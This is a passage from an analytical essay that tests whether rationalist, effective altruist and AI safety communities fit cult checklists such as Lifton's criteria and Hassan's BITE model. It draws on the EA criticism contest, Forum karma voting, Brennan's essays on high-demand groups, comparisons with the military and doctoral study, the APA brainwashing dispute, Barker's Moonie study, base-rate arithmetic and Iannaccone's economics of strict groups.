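| Sacred science | The weekly Sequences reading in Berkeley; Metz's "argument based on faith", aimed at much of Silicon Valley | Moderate for the canon, weak for the ban on doubt that Lifton had in mind |
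| Loading the language | The "metalanguage" in Cherwell; rationalist terms such as "lightcone", in all three communities | Strong for jargon, weak for phrases that end thought |
| Doctrine over person | The drowning child in *Yes, Rationalism is a Cult*; a Leaf graduate's complaint about missing empathy; both concern EA | Moderate. Some people do override their feelings, usually after hearing an argument they could reject |
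| Dispensing of existence | The objection, reported by Religion News Service, that extreme longtermism can value future people above those alive now | Very weak. It concerns a philosophical ranking, and nobody in the mainstream denies outsiders a right to live |

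## The case that the communities are demanding but healthy

Defenders of the communities concede that rationalists and effective altruists are odd, close-knit and hard on themselves, but say they lack the features that make a cult dangerous. Some go further and argue that a group can ask a great deal of its members and be good for them.

### No oath, no punishment, no orders

Nobody has to swear an oath, pay a fee or go through a ceremony to become an effective altruist, and the movement has no penalty for leaving. No central organisation tells rationalists when to sleep, whom to marry or what to wear, so most of the serious items under Hassan's behaviour heading don't apply. Newcomers can read the ideas free online, including the strangest ones, before going to a meeting, so nobody has to join, as Hassan did, without knowing what the group believes.

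Where the money goes also counts against calling effective altruism a cult. One effective altruist, who wrote anonymously to avoid becoming known for the subject, defined a cult as a closed group that uses a higher cause and social pressure to make members sacrifice their own needs to the personal needs of those above them. This resembles Lifton's third mark, exploitation from the top. Members who pledge 10 per cent of their income are supposed to give it to effective charities, not to senior effective altruists. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to the movement, publishes its records back to 2007 and a list of its own mistakes. Some donations do pay for the movement's own organisations and salaries, and the anonymous writer advised ordinary donors to prefer independent charities.

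The defence is weaker on informal pressure. The same writer said that members can come and go as they please, but warned that finding friends, partners and colleagues in one movement makes it harder to criticise or leave. The writer also worried about a small number of people in Oxford, London and the Bay Area who give one another jobs and grants, go to the same parties and sleep together. The writer proposed remedies including friends outside the movement, competitive pay and union membership for assistants, and a norm against senior members having relationships with junior ones. These are sensible, but a movement that needs them has some of the risks of a hierarchy even if it has no formal one.

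After The New York Times' article on Lighthaven, one rationalist went through a popular list of ten warning signs and conceded only one, that followers feel they can never be good enough. The rationalist sometimes felt guilty for not being rational or altruistic enough, and had friends who did too. The other nine answers were mostly reasonable. But one of the signs is that books or articles have documented abuses by the group, and the rationalist misread this as being about abuse by the group's critics, answering that rationalists don't dwell on it. Journalists have documented abuse in some of the offshoots, though that is weaker evidence about the mainstream.

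### Paying for criticism and voting it down

Information control is the easiest of the supposedly missing criteria to check, because published criticism leaves a record. In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest for criticism of the movement. *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming* offered $100,000 in prizes, with top prizes of $20,000. (Red teaming means attacking your own side's plans to find their weak points.) The organisers ended up paying $120,000 to 31 of 341 entries. They gave a second prize to Tyler Alterman, the former Centre for Effective Altruism director, for an essay on how destructive total commitment to the cause can be. A group practising information control would be unlikely to pay a former insider to publish that.

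How much the contest changed is less clear. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who read 170 entries reports dozens of new points but says most people make the same ones, some dating back to 2011. The judge offers several explanations, including that EA does not respond to its critics and that the critics do not read one another. One critic of the movement counted only four prizewinners that criticised effective altruism itself rather than an estimate or programme within it.

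The contest's worst failure concerned Sam Bankman-Fried. One entry warned about the movement's reliance on cryptocurrency billionaires like him a few months before FTX collapsed. According to *Doing EA Better*, a long critique that about ten anonymous effective altruists published in early 2023, the author used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, and the entry won nothing. Someone else posted a comment with well-evidenced reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, but deleted it after readers voted it down heavily. A reader of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* later complained that the top prizes had gone to long, well-formatted essays with incremental suggestions. But a judge publicly recommended the warning about conflicts of interest, and Mowshowitz's attack on the contest received an honourable mention. The movement had the warning and gave it too little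 weight, which is a serious failure of judgment but not censorship.

*Doing EA Better* explains this pattern by distinguishing shallow critiques from deep ones. A shallow critique proposes a technical adjustment in the movement's own language, such as rating an intervention 12 per cent higher. A deep critique questions the movement's basic methods, its politics or its prominent people. The essay praises EA's openness to shallow critiques but argues that people avoid making deep ones because they fear losing funding, much of which comes from a few closely connected funders.

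Its main example is *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticised common EA approaches to existential risk. Cremer and Kemp said they lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that senior scholars tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. They said they did not know whether this fear was justified. When they described their experience on the EA Forum, William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, apologised for it and offered to fund more work like theirs. A commenter on *How democratic is effective altruism really* offers a simpler explanation, that the paper got bad reviews because it was not very good. That could explain the reviews and even advice not to publish, but not why people cited the funders' feelings as a reason, if Cremer and Kemp report those conversations correctly.

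Other critics blame the EA Forum's voting system, which, like LessWrong's, gives more weight to the votes of users who have earned more points, called karma. Users can also choose to cast a "strong" vote. When Howard (2025) asked in *Poll* whether this was a good idea, Howard's own ordinary vote counted for 2 and a strong one for 6, compared with 1 and 2 for a user with 10 to 100 karma. Another user, Jason, gave an example in which twelve people vote on a comment. Nine cast ordinary upvotes worth 2 each, adding 18 points, and three cast strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7, subtracting 24. The comment ends at −6, which Jason believed was low enough for the site to hide it, although three-quarters of the voters upvoted it.

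Supporters of the system replied that heavier votes keep out trolls and fake accounts, and that people who have written useful things are better judges of what is useful. Toby Tremlett wrote that he agreed with most of the downvotes he saw and did not often see good material suppressed. After Bob Jacobs argued against "HBD", a label for claims of innate racial differences, Jacobs's older posts lost points too, which reduced Jacobs's voting power. The rules forbid retaliatory downvoting, but Jacobs thought it would go undetected unless someone did it on a large scale.

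The effect is probably strongest on newcomers. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that one or two strong votes matter most in the comments, where few people vote. Readers also go to the comments to see whether anyone disagrees with a post. A newcomer who finds the objections at the bottom may conclude that the community has considered and rejected them. Still, this does not resemble the surveillance that Lifton described, because a hidden comment remains on the site and its author can post the same words on Reddit, where everyone's vote counts equally.

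Critical posts can also do very well. An essay arguing that Open Philanthropy should move most of its near-term funding to animal welfare has 525 points and 126 comments, and appears in a list of the Forum's leading posts from 2023. *Doing EA Better* had a more inconsistent reception. Readers voted it up, and many asked its authors to break it into shorter pieces, but when they did, one of the pieces stood at −5 after 17 votes.

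Leading figures also take part in these quarrels. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, has publicly declared Open Philanthropy dead in its historical role in AI safety and EA. A participant in Howard's poll pointed out that Habryka, also one of the Centre for Effective Altruism's leading critics, had the second-highest karma on the Forum. A critic of comparable standing would be hard to find in the Unification Church.

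Defenders are therefore right that the mainstream does not practise information control as Hassan describes it. Fear of funders is a better objection than the votes, because it could stop people from writing at all. Nobody knows how large that effect is, because criticism that people were too frightened to publish is missing from the record. Habryka's example is only partly reassuring, since an established leader with his own institution risks less by offending a funder than a researcher whose grant is about to run out.

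### Why anyone would want demands

Ozy Brennan, who wrote the essay on rationalist cults, makes the second argument in three blog posts. The first, *Why join high demand groups?*, criticizes most advice about avoiding cults for assuming that people lose nothing by avoiding a harmless group. If that were true, people could simply avoid every demanding group. But Brennan belongs to one, effective altruism, and would lose something by leaving.

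Brennan wants to give away 10 per cent of income, avoid meat and eggs, work ambitiously and change opinions when the evidence changes, and doubts that willpower alone would be enough. Friends with the same aims make all this easier. Dinner has a vegetarian option by default, people respect a change of mind, and someone says so when Brennan behaves badly. Brennan once had a panic attack about an important task and told an intimidating friend to be disappointed if it did not get done. The fear of the friend's disappointment beat the other fear, and Brennan did the task. (Brennan does not recommend the method to beginners.)

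Brennan ranks the Mormons as more demanding than the Unitarians but less demanding than the Sea Org, Scientology's inner order. One reader doubted that the post described a high-demand group, since Brennan did not seem to be sacrificing much. That objection is fair. A circle of friends who share a pledge and some recipes is much easier to call healthy than a community where a researcher's job, visa and housing all depend on the same few people.

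Brennan's other two posts draw on a book about Catholic monks and nuns by Dom Dysmas de Lassus, the head of the Carthusians, an order known for its silence. Devlin's *Wounds in the Body* notes that the French original appeared around the time of a 2021 report revealing the scale of abuse in the French Catholic Church. An English edition, *Abuses in the Religious Life and the Path to Healing*, followed in 2023. Crisis Magazine's *Spiritual Abuse in the Heart of the Church* stresses that sexual abuse is not the book's main subject. De Lassus is a useful guide here because he has to distinguish a good monastery from an abusive one without treating demands as the problem. His own monks promise poverty, chastity and obedience for life.

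Brennan's second post, on identifying healthy high-demand groups, begins by ruling out good character as a test of whether a group is healthy. Members of a toxic group may be more generous, hard-working and self-controlled than members of a healthy one because the group has made them compete over these virtues. The toxic group may even do more good in the world. Toxic groups also distort real virtues, so that humility becomes self-hatred among Catholics, and concern for consequences can become tolerance of wrongdoing for the sake of some distant benefit among effective altruists. If Brennan is right, effective altruists can't rebut the charge of being a cult by pointing to malaria nets, and GiveWell's page of mistakes helps only as evidence that its leaders can admit them.

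In Brennan's reading of de Lassus, the better signs are patience with failure, few rules beyond the important ones, room for members to start their own projects, and high-status people who are kind and admit mistakes. The simplest sign is whether members are happy with their lives overall. Toxic groups know this and teach that misery is a deeper sort of joy, so Brennan advises members to spend a few hours away from the group, alone or with a trusted friend, before deciding whether they are happy. Brennan thinks a persistently unhappy member is in the wrong group, even if the group is healthy.

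### Conduct, conscience and the linchpin

De Lassus defines abuse by distinguishing two "forums". The external forum is conduct that concerns other people, such as jobs, church attendance, marriage or donations. The internal forum is thought and feeling, above all conscience. *The structure of ideological abuse*, Brennan's third post, defines spiritual abuse as improper intrusion into the internal forum, and uses "ideological abuse" for the same thing in any group, religious or not. An abusive group may also give members terrible orders about conduct, such as to fast when ill or drop their families, but they obey because the group has already taken over the part of the mind that would have refused.

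One survivor told de Lassus of feeling like a tree with its branches cut off. The community replied that this was wonderful, because God was pruning the tree for Heaven. When the survivor felt less and less alive, the community said that was normal. This fits what Lifton called "doctrine over person".

Banning groups from the internal forum would be useless, since many exist to change how people think, as a monastery should make a monk more loving and a rationality workshop should make beliefs more accurate. The question is whether the person remains free to judge what the group offers. A rule alone isn't enough to protect that freedom. *Tackling spiritual abuse in religious communities* (2021) notes that canon law, the Catholic Church's legal code, already separates the internal and external forums in theory, but many communities ignore this and the responsible Vatican office often fails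 to intervene.

Abusive groups usually have what de Lassus calls a linchpin, a person or small circle whose wishes the whole group accommodates. The linchpin may hold no office. Brennan has known some who never raised their voices, and suggests that a linchpin can be a supposed victim whom everybody protects, the person who takes the minutes, or a popular writer whose readers believe that good arguments alone persuaded them. Brennan passes on a friend's question for finding one: when two people cannot both get what they want, who always wins, and is there a good reason for it? Linchpins also tend to be exempt from the rules. The founder of one community celebrated Mass barefoot to show his humility, but lived comfortably in his own building while the others slept in badly heated dormitories.

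This weakens one of the defenders' favourite arguments, that nobody leads the rationalists. A community without a leader can still have a linchpin, whose followers make it their main business to protect the linchpin's feelings and prevent contradiction. Brennan thinks an abusive group without a linchpin will tend to acquire one. Yudkowsky is the obvious candidate in the mainstream, but he gets his way too seldom to qualify. The large funders fit better. The scholars who allegedly tried to stop *Democratising Risk* were doing something similar on the funders' behalf, whether or not the funders wanted it. Habryka's popularity on the Forum is evidence against the whole movement behaving this way.

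Brennan takes three themes of abuse from de Lassus.

- **Claiming authority over conscience** means replacing a person's moral judgment with the group's. It includes punishing disagreement over practical matters, forcing people to reveal their private thoughts, and telling them that God wants them to join or that a wish to leave comes from the Devil. One sister asked why she could not read her order's rule and heard that it was too sublime for anyone who had not yet taken vows.
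- **Total self-abandonment** means that a member stops acting as an independent person. The Legionaries of Christ, a Catholic order, used to vow never to discredit a superior and to report anyone who did. Among rationalists, Brennan says, the same thing could happen without a vow, if people came to assume that a "high-level rationalist" must have better judgment and ethics than they do.
- **Spiritual doctrine** means giving ordinary matters a cosmic meaning. If God has an opinion on whether you wear a sweater, whoever speaks for God can choose your clothes. The doctrine can also make terrible things look small, as when an abuser calls sex a special grace that sets the couple above ordinary laws.

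The third theme is the most awkward for people who expect AI to cause human extinction, because almost anything, including sleep, friendships and weekend plans, can seem to affect humanity's survival. Brennan answers that some matters have to remain unimportant and that a group's teachings should not cover them. Brennan also argues that the more seriously people act on unusual beliefs, the more damage false ones can do. A mistaken theory of the Trinity is unlikely to hurt anybody, but a group could do great harm by using a mistaken theory of psychology to decide how to treat its members.

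### A job at a frontier AI company

Brennan says members must be free to disagree on several questions, including whether to work for a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models. Suppose Ana belongs to an AI safety group, shares a house with five other members, and has an offer to do safety research at such a company. Her housemates believe the companies are racing towards a catastrophe and that good researchers help them look respectable. Ana thinks somebody careful should work there. The answers below apply Brennan's signs to her case.

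| What is at issue | A healthy answer | An abusive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's judgment | Her housemates argue hard, and she can leave the table unconvinced | The argument continues until she says that she agrees |
| Expertise | She trusts specialists on how models work and weighs the moral question herself | Senior members have settled the matter, so her doubts show that she reasons badly |
| Her wishes | She can want the job whether or not she takes it | Wanting it shows that she is selfish or corrupt |
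| Her private thoughts | She chooses whom to confide in | A house meeting demands her real motives and passes them on to a funder |
| Time to think | She takes a quiet week away | Someone fills every evening with another talk about her decision |
| Home and friends | She keeps her room, or moves out and still comes to dinner | She loses both on the day she signs the contract |

The same signs apply if the housemates want her to take the job and she refuses. A group that calls her a coward for turning down influence over AI claims just as much authority over her conscience.

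Some pressure is legitimate. A nonprofit that campaigns against the companies can refuse to employ somebody who also works for one, because an employer may set terms for the job. But it can't tell Ana whom to date. Her friends can tell her that she is making a terrible mistake and be disappointed in her, which is the kind of friendship Brennan values in the first post. This is in some tension with the third post, where Brennan calls it inherently toxic for a community to pressure people to want something different. Consent resolves part of the tension, because Brennan asked the intimidating friend to be disappointed. Ana hasn't asked her friends for that.

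A harder objection comes from a housemate who sincerely believes that Ana's employer may kill everyone. Staying friends with Ana may then feel like staying friends with someone who makes nerve gas. Brennan counts it as a good sign when a community punishes roughly the same beliefs as the wider society, such as Nazism. By that standard, shunning Ana would be a warning sign, because most people think a job in AI is respectable. The housemate will answer that most people are wrong about AI, and Brennan's guideline can't be used to refute that. The guideline is still useful, because a group that trusts its own moral judgment over everyone else's has fewer outside checks when it turns on a member.

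The mainstream seems to tolerate both choices, judging by the mixed parties Brennan describes. A strict group house could still treat Ana badly, and a general norm would give her little protection there.

### Testimony from inside

Most of the people who make this case belong to the communities they defend. Brennan discloses freelance work for the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, and says no client looked at *The structure of ideological abuse* before publication. The anonymous effective altruist loves being part of the movement. The rationalist with the list of ten signs became much happier and made close friends after joining. Commenters pointed out that people inside a cult seldom believe they are in one, and that a devout Mormon would defend the Mormon church just as sincerely.

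Insiders know things that outsiders cannot easily see, and their testimony is most credible where it goes against their interests. The rationalist's admission of guilt and the anonymous writer's worries about senior people and sex are stronger evidence than either person's general assurances. The rationalist also stated confidently that the communities have no pattern of abuse, no cover-ups and no shaming of victims. A contented member cannot know that, because they would be unlikely to hear from the victims of a successful cover-up.

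De Lassus's framework has a similar limitation. It comes from a superior's long reflection on communities with vows, a written rule and a recognised head, and Brennan applies it by analogy to group houses and online forums. The analogy is often illuminating, and it gives members more useful warning signs to look for than strange clothes. But Brennan does not measure how often these signs occur among rationalists or effective altruists, and a reader who already trusts the community could conclude that it shows none of them.

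During Howard's poll on the Forum's voting system, Jacobs made the related point that people the system had driven away, Jacobs among them, would mostly not be there to vote against it.

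## The case that cult checklists catch too much

Critics and defenders mostly argue about how many warning signs these communities show. Other writers doubt that the signs are worth counting, because they also appear in institutions that few people would call cults. In Clearer Thinking's *Cults and Social Needs* (2021), the podcast host Spencer Greenberg guesses that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start to call a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. His guest, Alice Mottola, cited the rationality community as a group that gets this label, though Mottola doesn't think it fits.

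One way to test a checklist is to apply it to demanding institutions that most people accept. Hassan's BITE model suits this test because its items are specific enough to check.

### An army, a startup and a doctorate

Basic military training deliberately does much of what the BITE model lists. *Joining the Ranks* (McGurk, Cotting and colleagues, 2013) approvingly describes it as a form of intense indoctrination. Three of the paper's four authors were senior American officers, and the stages they describe come from a line of research that includes Lifton's. First the military cuts recruits off from family and friends, keeps them busy from early morning until bedtime, and gives them identical uniforms and haircuts. Recruits stop going by their first names, and Marine recruits have to speak of themselves in the third person. Exhaustion makes them easier to persuade, because tired people have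 little attention left for judging a message and tend to accept it from anyone with authority. At first recruits go along to avoid punishment. Many later come to believe in what they are doing, though some never do.

Some of the matches between military training and Hassan's list are surprisingly exact. *Dr. Steven Hassan's BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (Hassan, 2023) lists singing and chanting among the techniques for stopping thought. Military recruits sing as they march, often about a civilian world "back on the block".

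A hypothetical software company has eight employees and enough money for eleven months. The founders tell everyone this is the most important work they will ever do. Employees eat dinner at their desks, earn shares they forfeit if they leave early, and sign agreements not to discuss the product. Only the founders see the accounts. Few people in San Francisco would find any of this strange, and the investor Peter Thiel has argued that every transformative business has something cultish about it.

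An English professor writing as Thomas H. Benton compared doctoral study to a cult in *Is Graduate School a Cult?* (2004), complaining that graduate education does little for many students' mental freedom and damages some of them psychologically. Klein (2010), in *Is Grad School a Cult?*, thought the argument also applied to the social sciences and asked readers whether a list of cult characteristics sounded familiar. The list began with a "major time commitment" for indoctrination and ritual. Benton (2009), in *Graduate School in the Humanities*, made the more serious charge that universities exploit students' idealism and energy while professors fail to warn applicants about the job market. Benton added that doctoral training teaches people to see life outside academia as failure. Hassan's list covers the last two complaints with its items on withholding information and on teaching members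 that nobody can be fulfilled outside the group.

The table compares all three with Hassan's headings, using a humanities department that fits Benton's description.

| Heading | Basic training | The invented startup | A doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Meets most of the non-violent items, including housing, hair, sleep, leisure and obedience. Recruits keep their pay | Long hours and some financial dependence. Staff choose their own homes, clothes and partners | Long hours, low pay, and a supervisor's permission for major decisions. Students run their own private lives |
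| Information | Very little outside contact for some weeks, and a buddy system. Recruits know what they have joined | Founders decide who knows what. Staff can read anything and talk to anyone, apart from company secrets | Professors may keep quiet about jobs. Students otherwise read critics as part of their work |
| Thought | A new form of address, slogans, and a sharp line between comrades and enemies. Recruits also learn to recognise immoral actions | Slogans and one shared picture of the future. Staff can say that the plan is bad | Jargon and rival schools. Students earn the degree partly by criticising earlier work |
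| Emotion | Fear of punishment and exclusion. Walking out can be a crime | Swings between praise and panic, and guilt about going home early. Leaving costs money but carries no disgrace | Feelings of unworthiness, and a belief that leaving means failure |

Basic training easily meets Hassan's test of overall effect, since armies train recruits to obey. The startup and the doctorate are borderline, so the verdict would depend heavily on who scored them. Even very mild groups can end up on the list. In *B.I.T.E Model Analysis of the Unitarian Universalist Association*, which Hassan's own organisation hosts, Eklof (2024) applies the model to a denomination that Brennan uses as an example of an undemanding one. Eklof, a Unitarian minister, grants at the start that the association would struggle to control anyone's behaviour.

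Edgar Schein, whose work Hassan built on, saw the problem decades ago. According to Bitter Winter, Schein thought Chinese coercive persuasion had much the same basic structure as persuasion in Western institutions. He warned that people who condemn the Communists' methods but admire similar ones in religious orders or corporations are judging the ideas and not the methods. McGurk and colleagues come close to doing this when they distinguish the army from a cult mainly by its values, such as integrity, honour and killing only enemy combatants. Those are good values, but most cults also believe that theirs are good, so the distinction doesn't much help someone who doesn't already know which group to trust.

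### The quarrel over brainwashing

In the 1980s, former members sued religious movements in American courts, and psychologists testified that the movements had controlled the plaintiffs' minds. *Psychiatric Testimony in "Cult" Litigation* (1987) points out that the familiar cases of brainwashing had usually involved prisoners and hostages, while these plaintiffs had joined voluntarily. The American Psychological Association (APA) had meanwhile set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control, chaired by Margaret Singer.

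The APA handled the matter badly. In *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, Thomas (1986) told the task force that members of the board responsible for it mostly thought the draft was good, with some reservations about its narrow scope. On 10 February 1987, before the board had ruled on the report, the APA signed a brief in a lawsuit against the Unification Church. The brief said that the scientific community did not accept the theory of coercive persuasion as applied to new religious movements. CESNUR's *Documents on Brainwashing Controversies and the APA* dates the motion to withdraw the brief to 27 March. On 11 May the board rejected the task force's report.

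The American Psychological Association's *Memorandum* (1987) says the report "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" needed for the association's approval. The two outside reviewers were harsher. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing. Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut said no good data existed in the field, and that the report drew strong conclusions from anecdotes and flawed studies. His most important objection for checklists was that the dependency the report attributed to cults could also occur in psychotherapy, between doctors and patients, and between some parents and children.

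Massimo Introvigne, who directs CESNUR, an Italian centre for the study of new religions, spent years telling audiences that the American Psychological Association (APA) had declared brainwashing theories unscientific. *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association* (Amitrani and Di Marzio, 2000) reports that, according to the last substantive paragraph of the APA memorandum, the board did not think it had enough information to take a position. Introvigne answers that the APA withdrew its earlier brief for procedural reasons and never called it inaccurate. Amitrani and Di Marzio reply that the APA never adopted the brief as its view either. They published in a journal devoted to the study of cults, so neither side is neutral, but they are right about the wording of the memorandum.

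Introvigne has better evidence in a 1990 ruling by a federal judge in California, who excluded Singer's testimony because theories of coercive persuasion by religious cults were not established well enough to serve as evidence. Introvigne also reports in *Brainwashing* that a solid majority of scholars of religion reject the idea. The ruling and the board's memorandum show that supporters of the theory had failed to prove it by then. A checklist of conduct can still be useful, because a group may lie to its members or punish them for asking questions whether or not "brainwashing" names a real psychological process.

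### Barker's study of the Moonies

The best evidence against the strong form of the theory comes from Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics who studied how people joined the Unification Church. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that a member suggested the study because he worried that another sociologist was about to describe the movement using only press reports and one disaffected former member. She negotiated for about two years before she began, insisting on independent research money and a complete list of British members so that she could choose whom to interview at random.

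The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

Barker then followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not become members, and most who joined left of their own accord within two years, which is evidence against the claim that the church had irresistible techniques. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book *The Making of a Moonie*, reports that 10 per cent joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later. An American study of 104 potential converts at about the same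 time had very similar results, so British reserve probably doesn't explain the figures.

Barker concluded, convincingly, that the techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. But 4 per cent still means that about forty in every thousand people gave their working lives to Moon after a workshop. The percentages also don't show how the church treated those forty, and a movement can be bad at recruiting and still control the few who stay. Barker's fieldwork suggests that the church did control them in some ways. She noticed that members saw outsiders as satanic and could hardly discuss their doubts with one another, because the listener might feel obliged to report them to the leaders. Hassan's checklist includes both dividing people into insiders and outsiders and reporting deviant thoughts.

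A high dropout rate would therefore be a weak defence of the AI safety and effective altruist communities. It would show that newcomers can leave, which matters, but not whether a researcher who has stayed for eight years can.

### Consent and outside scrutiny

Hassan does not think that every item on his list makes a group a cult. In *The Influence Continuum*, he places influence on a scale from healthy to unhealthy and argues that two members of the same organisation can be at different points on it. His example is a homophobic church, where a lesbian teenager is under much more pressure than a straight married man with children. A verdict on a whole community can miss such differences. A well-known rationalist with savings and a newcomer who sleeps on a friend's sofa may attend the same parties but have very different freedom to disagree. The checklist still doesn't work as a test, though,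 because someone has to decide where on the scale a group becomes abusive.

A better reply is that armies tell people what they are joining. Singer and Lalich list nineteen differences in *How the United States Marine Corps Differs from Cults*, but some don't hold for boot camp. They say that recruits keep their access to telephone, mail and family, but Columbia Journalism Review's *Corps Values*, by a writer whose stepson had just enlisted, says that recruits get no visits or e-mail and that the isolation can feel "cult-like". Marines are free to leave when their enlistment ends, as Singer and Lalich say, but a Marine who leaves earlier can go to prison, whereas a Moonie could legally leave at any time.

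The stronger differences are in what a recruit agrees to and who oversees the organisation. Marines sign up for a known term, keep their pay and property, can complain to an inspector general, and can use civilian lawyers and police. Congress can investigate the Corps. Singer and Lalich, in *The Process of Brainwashing, Psychological Coercion, and Thought Reform*, distinguish indoctrination from thought reform on the same grounds. Hassan's list includes deception, but none of its fifty items covers whether membership has an end date or whether a member can appeal to anyone outside the group. The best answer to the army comparison therefore relies partly on criteria that the BITE model leaves out.

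Defenders of the model can also say that ordinary institutions sometimes deserve to be flagged. Psychiatric Times' *Putting the New Framework Into Practice* explains that authoritarian control can exist in any relationship, as long as the group relies on these methods as policy. In 1956 a Marine drill instructor marched a platoon into a tidal creek at night, and six recruits drowned. The Corps then added another layer of command oversight, according to *United States Marine Corps Recruit Training*. The American army now forbids drill sergeants to befriend trainees on social media, as Task & Purpose's *Army tells drill sergeants to stop posting videos of recruits* reports. The army has such rules because intense training gives instructors power that they can abuse. Beit-Hallahmi, who strongly criticized the task force's report, similarly told his fellow psychologists to deal with abuse in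 private therapy before they took on strange religions.

"A PhD is like that too" is an incomplete defence of a rationalist organisation, because some supervisors mistreat and exploit their doctoral students. It also matters where people can turn for help. A student can usually complain to a university office that is independent of the supervisor, and an employee of an AI safety nonprofit at least has employment law. Someone who lives in a group house and quarrels with its most admired resident may have only mutual friends to appeal to.

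### How false alarms add up

A checklist that often flags harmless groups is much less informative than it looks, because harmless groups are more common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 intense groups, or 1 per cent, are abusive. A checklist flags 90 per cent of the abusive groups and 30 per cent of the others.

| Invented checklist | Abusive groups flagged, out of 100 | Other groups flagged, out of 9,900 | Chance that a flagged group is abusive |
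|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, with 30% false alarms | 90 | 2,970 | 90 in 3,060, about 3% |
| Catches 100%, with 30% false alarms | 100 | 2,970 | 100 in 3,070, about 3% |
| Catches 90%, with 2% false alarms | 90 | 198 | 90 in 288, about 31% |
| Catches 60%, with 2% false alarms | 60 | 198 | 60 in 258, about 23% |

Detecting every abusive group barely helps if the list's false-alarm rate stays at 30 per cent. Cutting that rate to 2 per cent makes a flag about ten times as informative, and the list is still far better than the original even if the stricter wording misses four abusive groups in ten. If *p* is the share of groups that are abusive, *d* the share of abusive groups that the list detects and *f* its false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged group is abusive is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

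A clean result on the broad checklist is still reassuring, because only 10 of the 6,940 groups it doesn't flag are abusive, or about one in 700. The chance that a flagged group is abusive also depends heavily on how common abuse is among the groups being checked. If 10 per cent of intense groups were abusive, that chance would be 25 per cent. Someone looking at a group that several former members have accused of abuse should therefore start from a higher probability than someone looking at a random reading circle.

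Nobody knows the real figures, and people's impressions are a poor guide. Students in British Columbia told Barker that the province had hundreds of Moonies, but it had only four, and she took a couple of days to find them.

False alarms can do serious damage. Barker describes parents who paid "deprogrammers", sometimes tens of thousands of dollars, to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their beliefs. Most of those children would probably have left without help. Many instead went back to the movement more committed and no longer trusted their parents. Calling a reading group a cult has milder consequences, but it can still frighten a family or lead to someone losing a job.

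### Which items discriminate

Long hours, jargon, a shared mission, unusual habits and guilt about not doing enough mostly describe how intense a group is. Armies, startups and doctoral programs all have several of these traits. A group that met Hassan's items on rape, torture and murder would almost certainly be abusive, but most abusive groups would not meet them, and anyone who knew of such crimes should call the police regardless of any checklist.

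The more useful items are deception about what the group is or will demand, punishment for talking to critics or former members, pressure to report other people's private doubts, and teaching members to fear what will happen if they leave. The list should also cover whether members can appeal to someone outside the group, and whether its leaders profit from members' sacrifices, as in Lifton's third mark. The items need narrow wording, such as "punishes members for reading its critics" instead of "restricts information", which also applies to boot camp and every company with a trade secret. Two or three of these signs together should be much rarer in ordinary institutions than any one alone, but that is a guess until somebody asks the same questions about armies, laboratories and startups. Most people already seem to weigh the signs roughly this way, since Clearer Thinking found that limits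 on alternative viewpoints predicted how cultish a group seemed far better than odd rituals did.

By this standard, the most worrying charges against the mainstream communities are less well supported than the milder ones. The communities clearly use jargon, but that is almost no evidence of abuse. The reported fear of offending funders is harder to document but matters more, because it concerns what happens to people who disagree. Outsiders can hear the jargon for themselves, but they usually learn about deception or punishment only from people who have fallen out with the group or left it.

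## Whether costly demands show control or commitment

When people give away a tenth of their income or move to another continent to work on AI safety, outsiders sometimes suspect manipulation. The economist Laurence Iannaccone offered another explanation for sacrifices of this kind. Some groups are worth belonging to only if most members put in real effort, and demanding or strange rules drive away people who wouldn't. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), he used a mathematical model to show that perfectly rational members can be better off with such rules than without them. He wrote mainly about religions but extended the argument to secular groups.

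If Iannaccone is right, a demand that looks senseless from outside isn't by itself evidence of control. But a leader who wants to isolate his followers can make the same demand, so it isn't evidence of freedom either.

### How a costly rule can help the people who obey it

*Religious Clubs* (Carvalho 2018), a review of the research that Iannaccone started, opens with San Francisco's Summer of Love. In 1967 college students squatted in the Haight-Ashbury district, played music in the park, and gave out free food, clothing and medical care. They came back the next year, but many other people came for the free food with no interest in the movement's ideals, and the movement collapsed.

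Economists use the term "free riders" for people who enjoy what a group produces without helping to produce it. Iannaccone treats religion as a "club good", something members produce and share, such as a moving worship service or help for a family in trouble. Each member gets more out of it when the others put more in, an effect he calls "participatory crowding". A church can see what people wear and whether they drink more easily than it can measure how sincerely they pray or how willingly they visit the sick, so it makes rules about clothes and alcohol. These rules demand sacrifice, meaning the money and pleasures members give up, and bring stigma, meaning outsiders' disapproval.

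Carvalho separates two effects of these rules. Screening keeps out people who don't care enough about the group to follow them. Substitution changes the behaviour of those who join. Someone who can no longer go to bars has less to do elsewhere, so they spend more evenings with the group. Iannaccone applied the idea to American denominations in a 1994 article, *Why Strict Churches Are Strong*. He argued, in a passage that Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes, that strictness removes the "seductive middle-ground" between joining fully and staying away.

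A simplified version of the model has three quantities: *Q* is each member's benefit, which equals the average number of hours members give; *c* is the burden a rule places on a particular member; and *v* is the value of life outside the group. If we ignore the effort of giving those hours, a member stays when *Q* − *c* is at least *v*.

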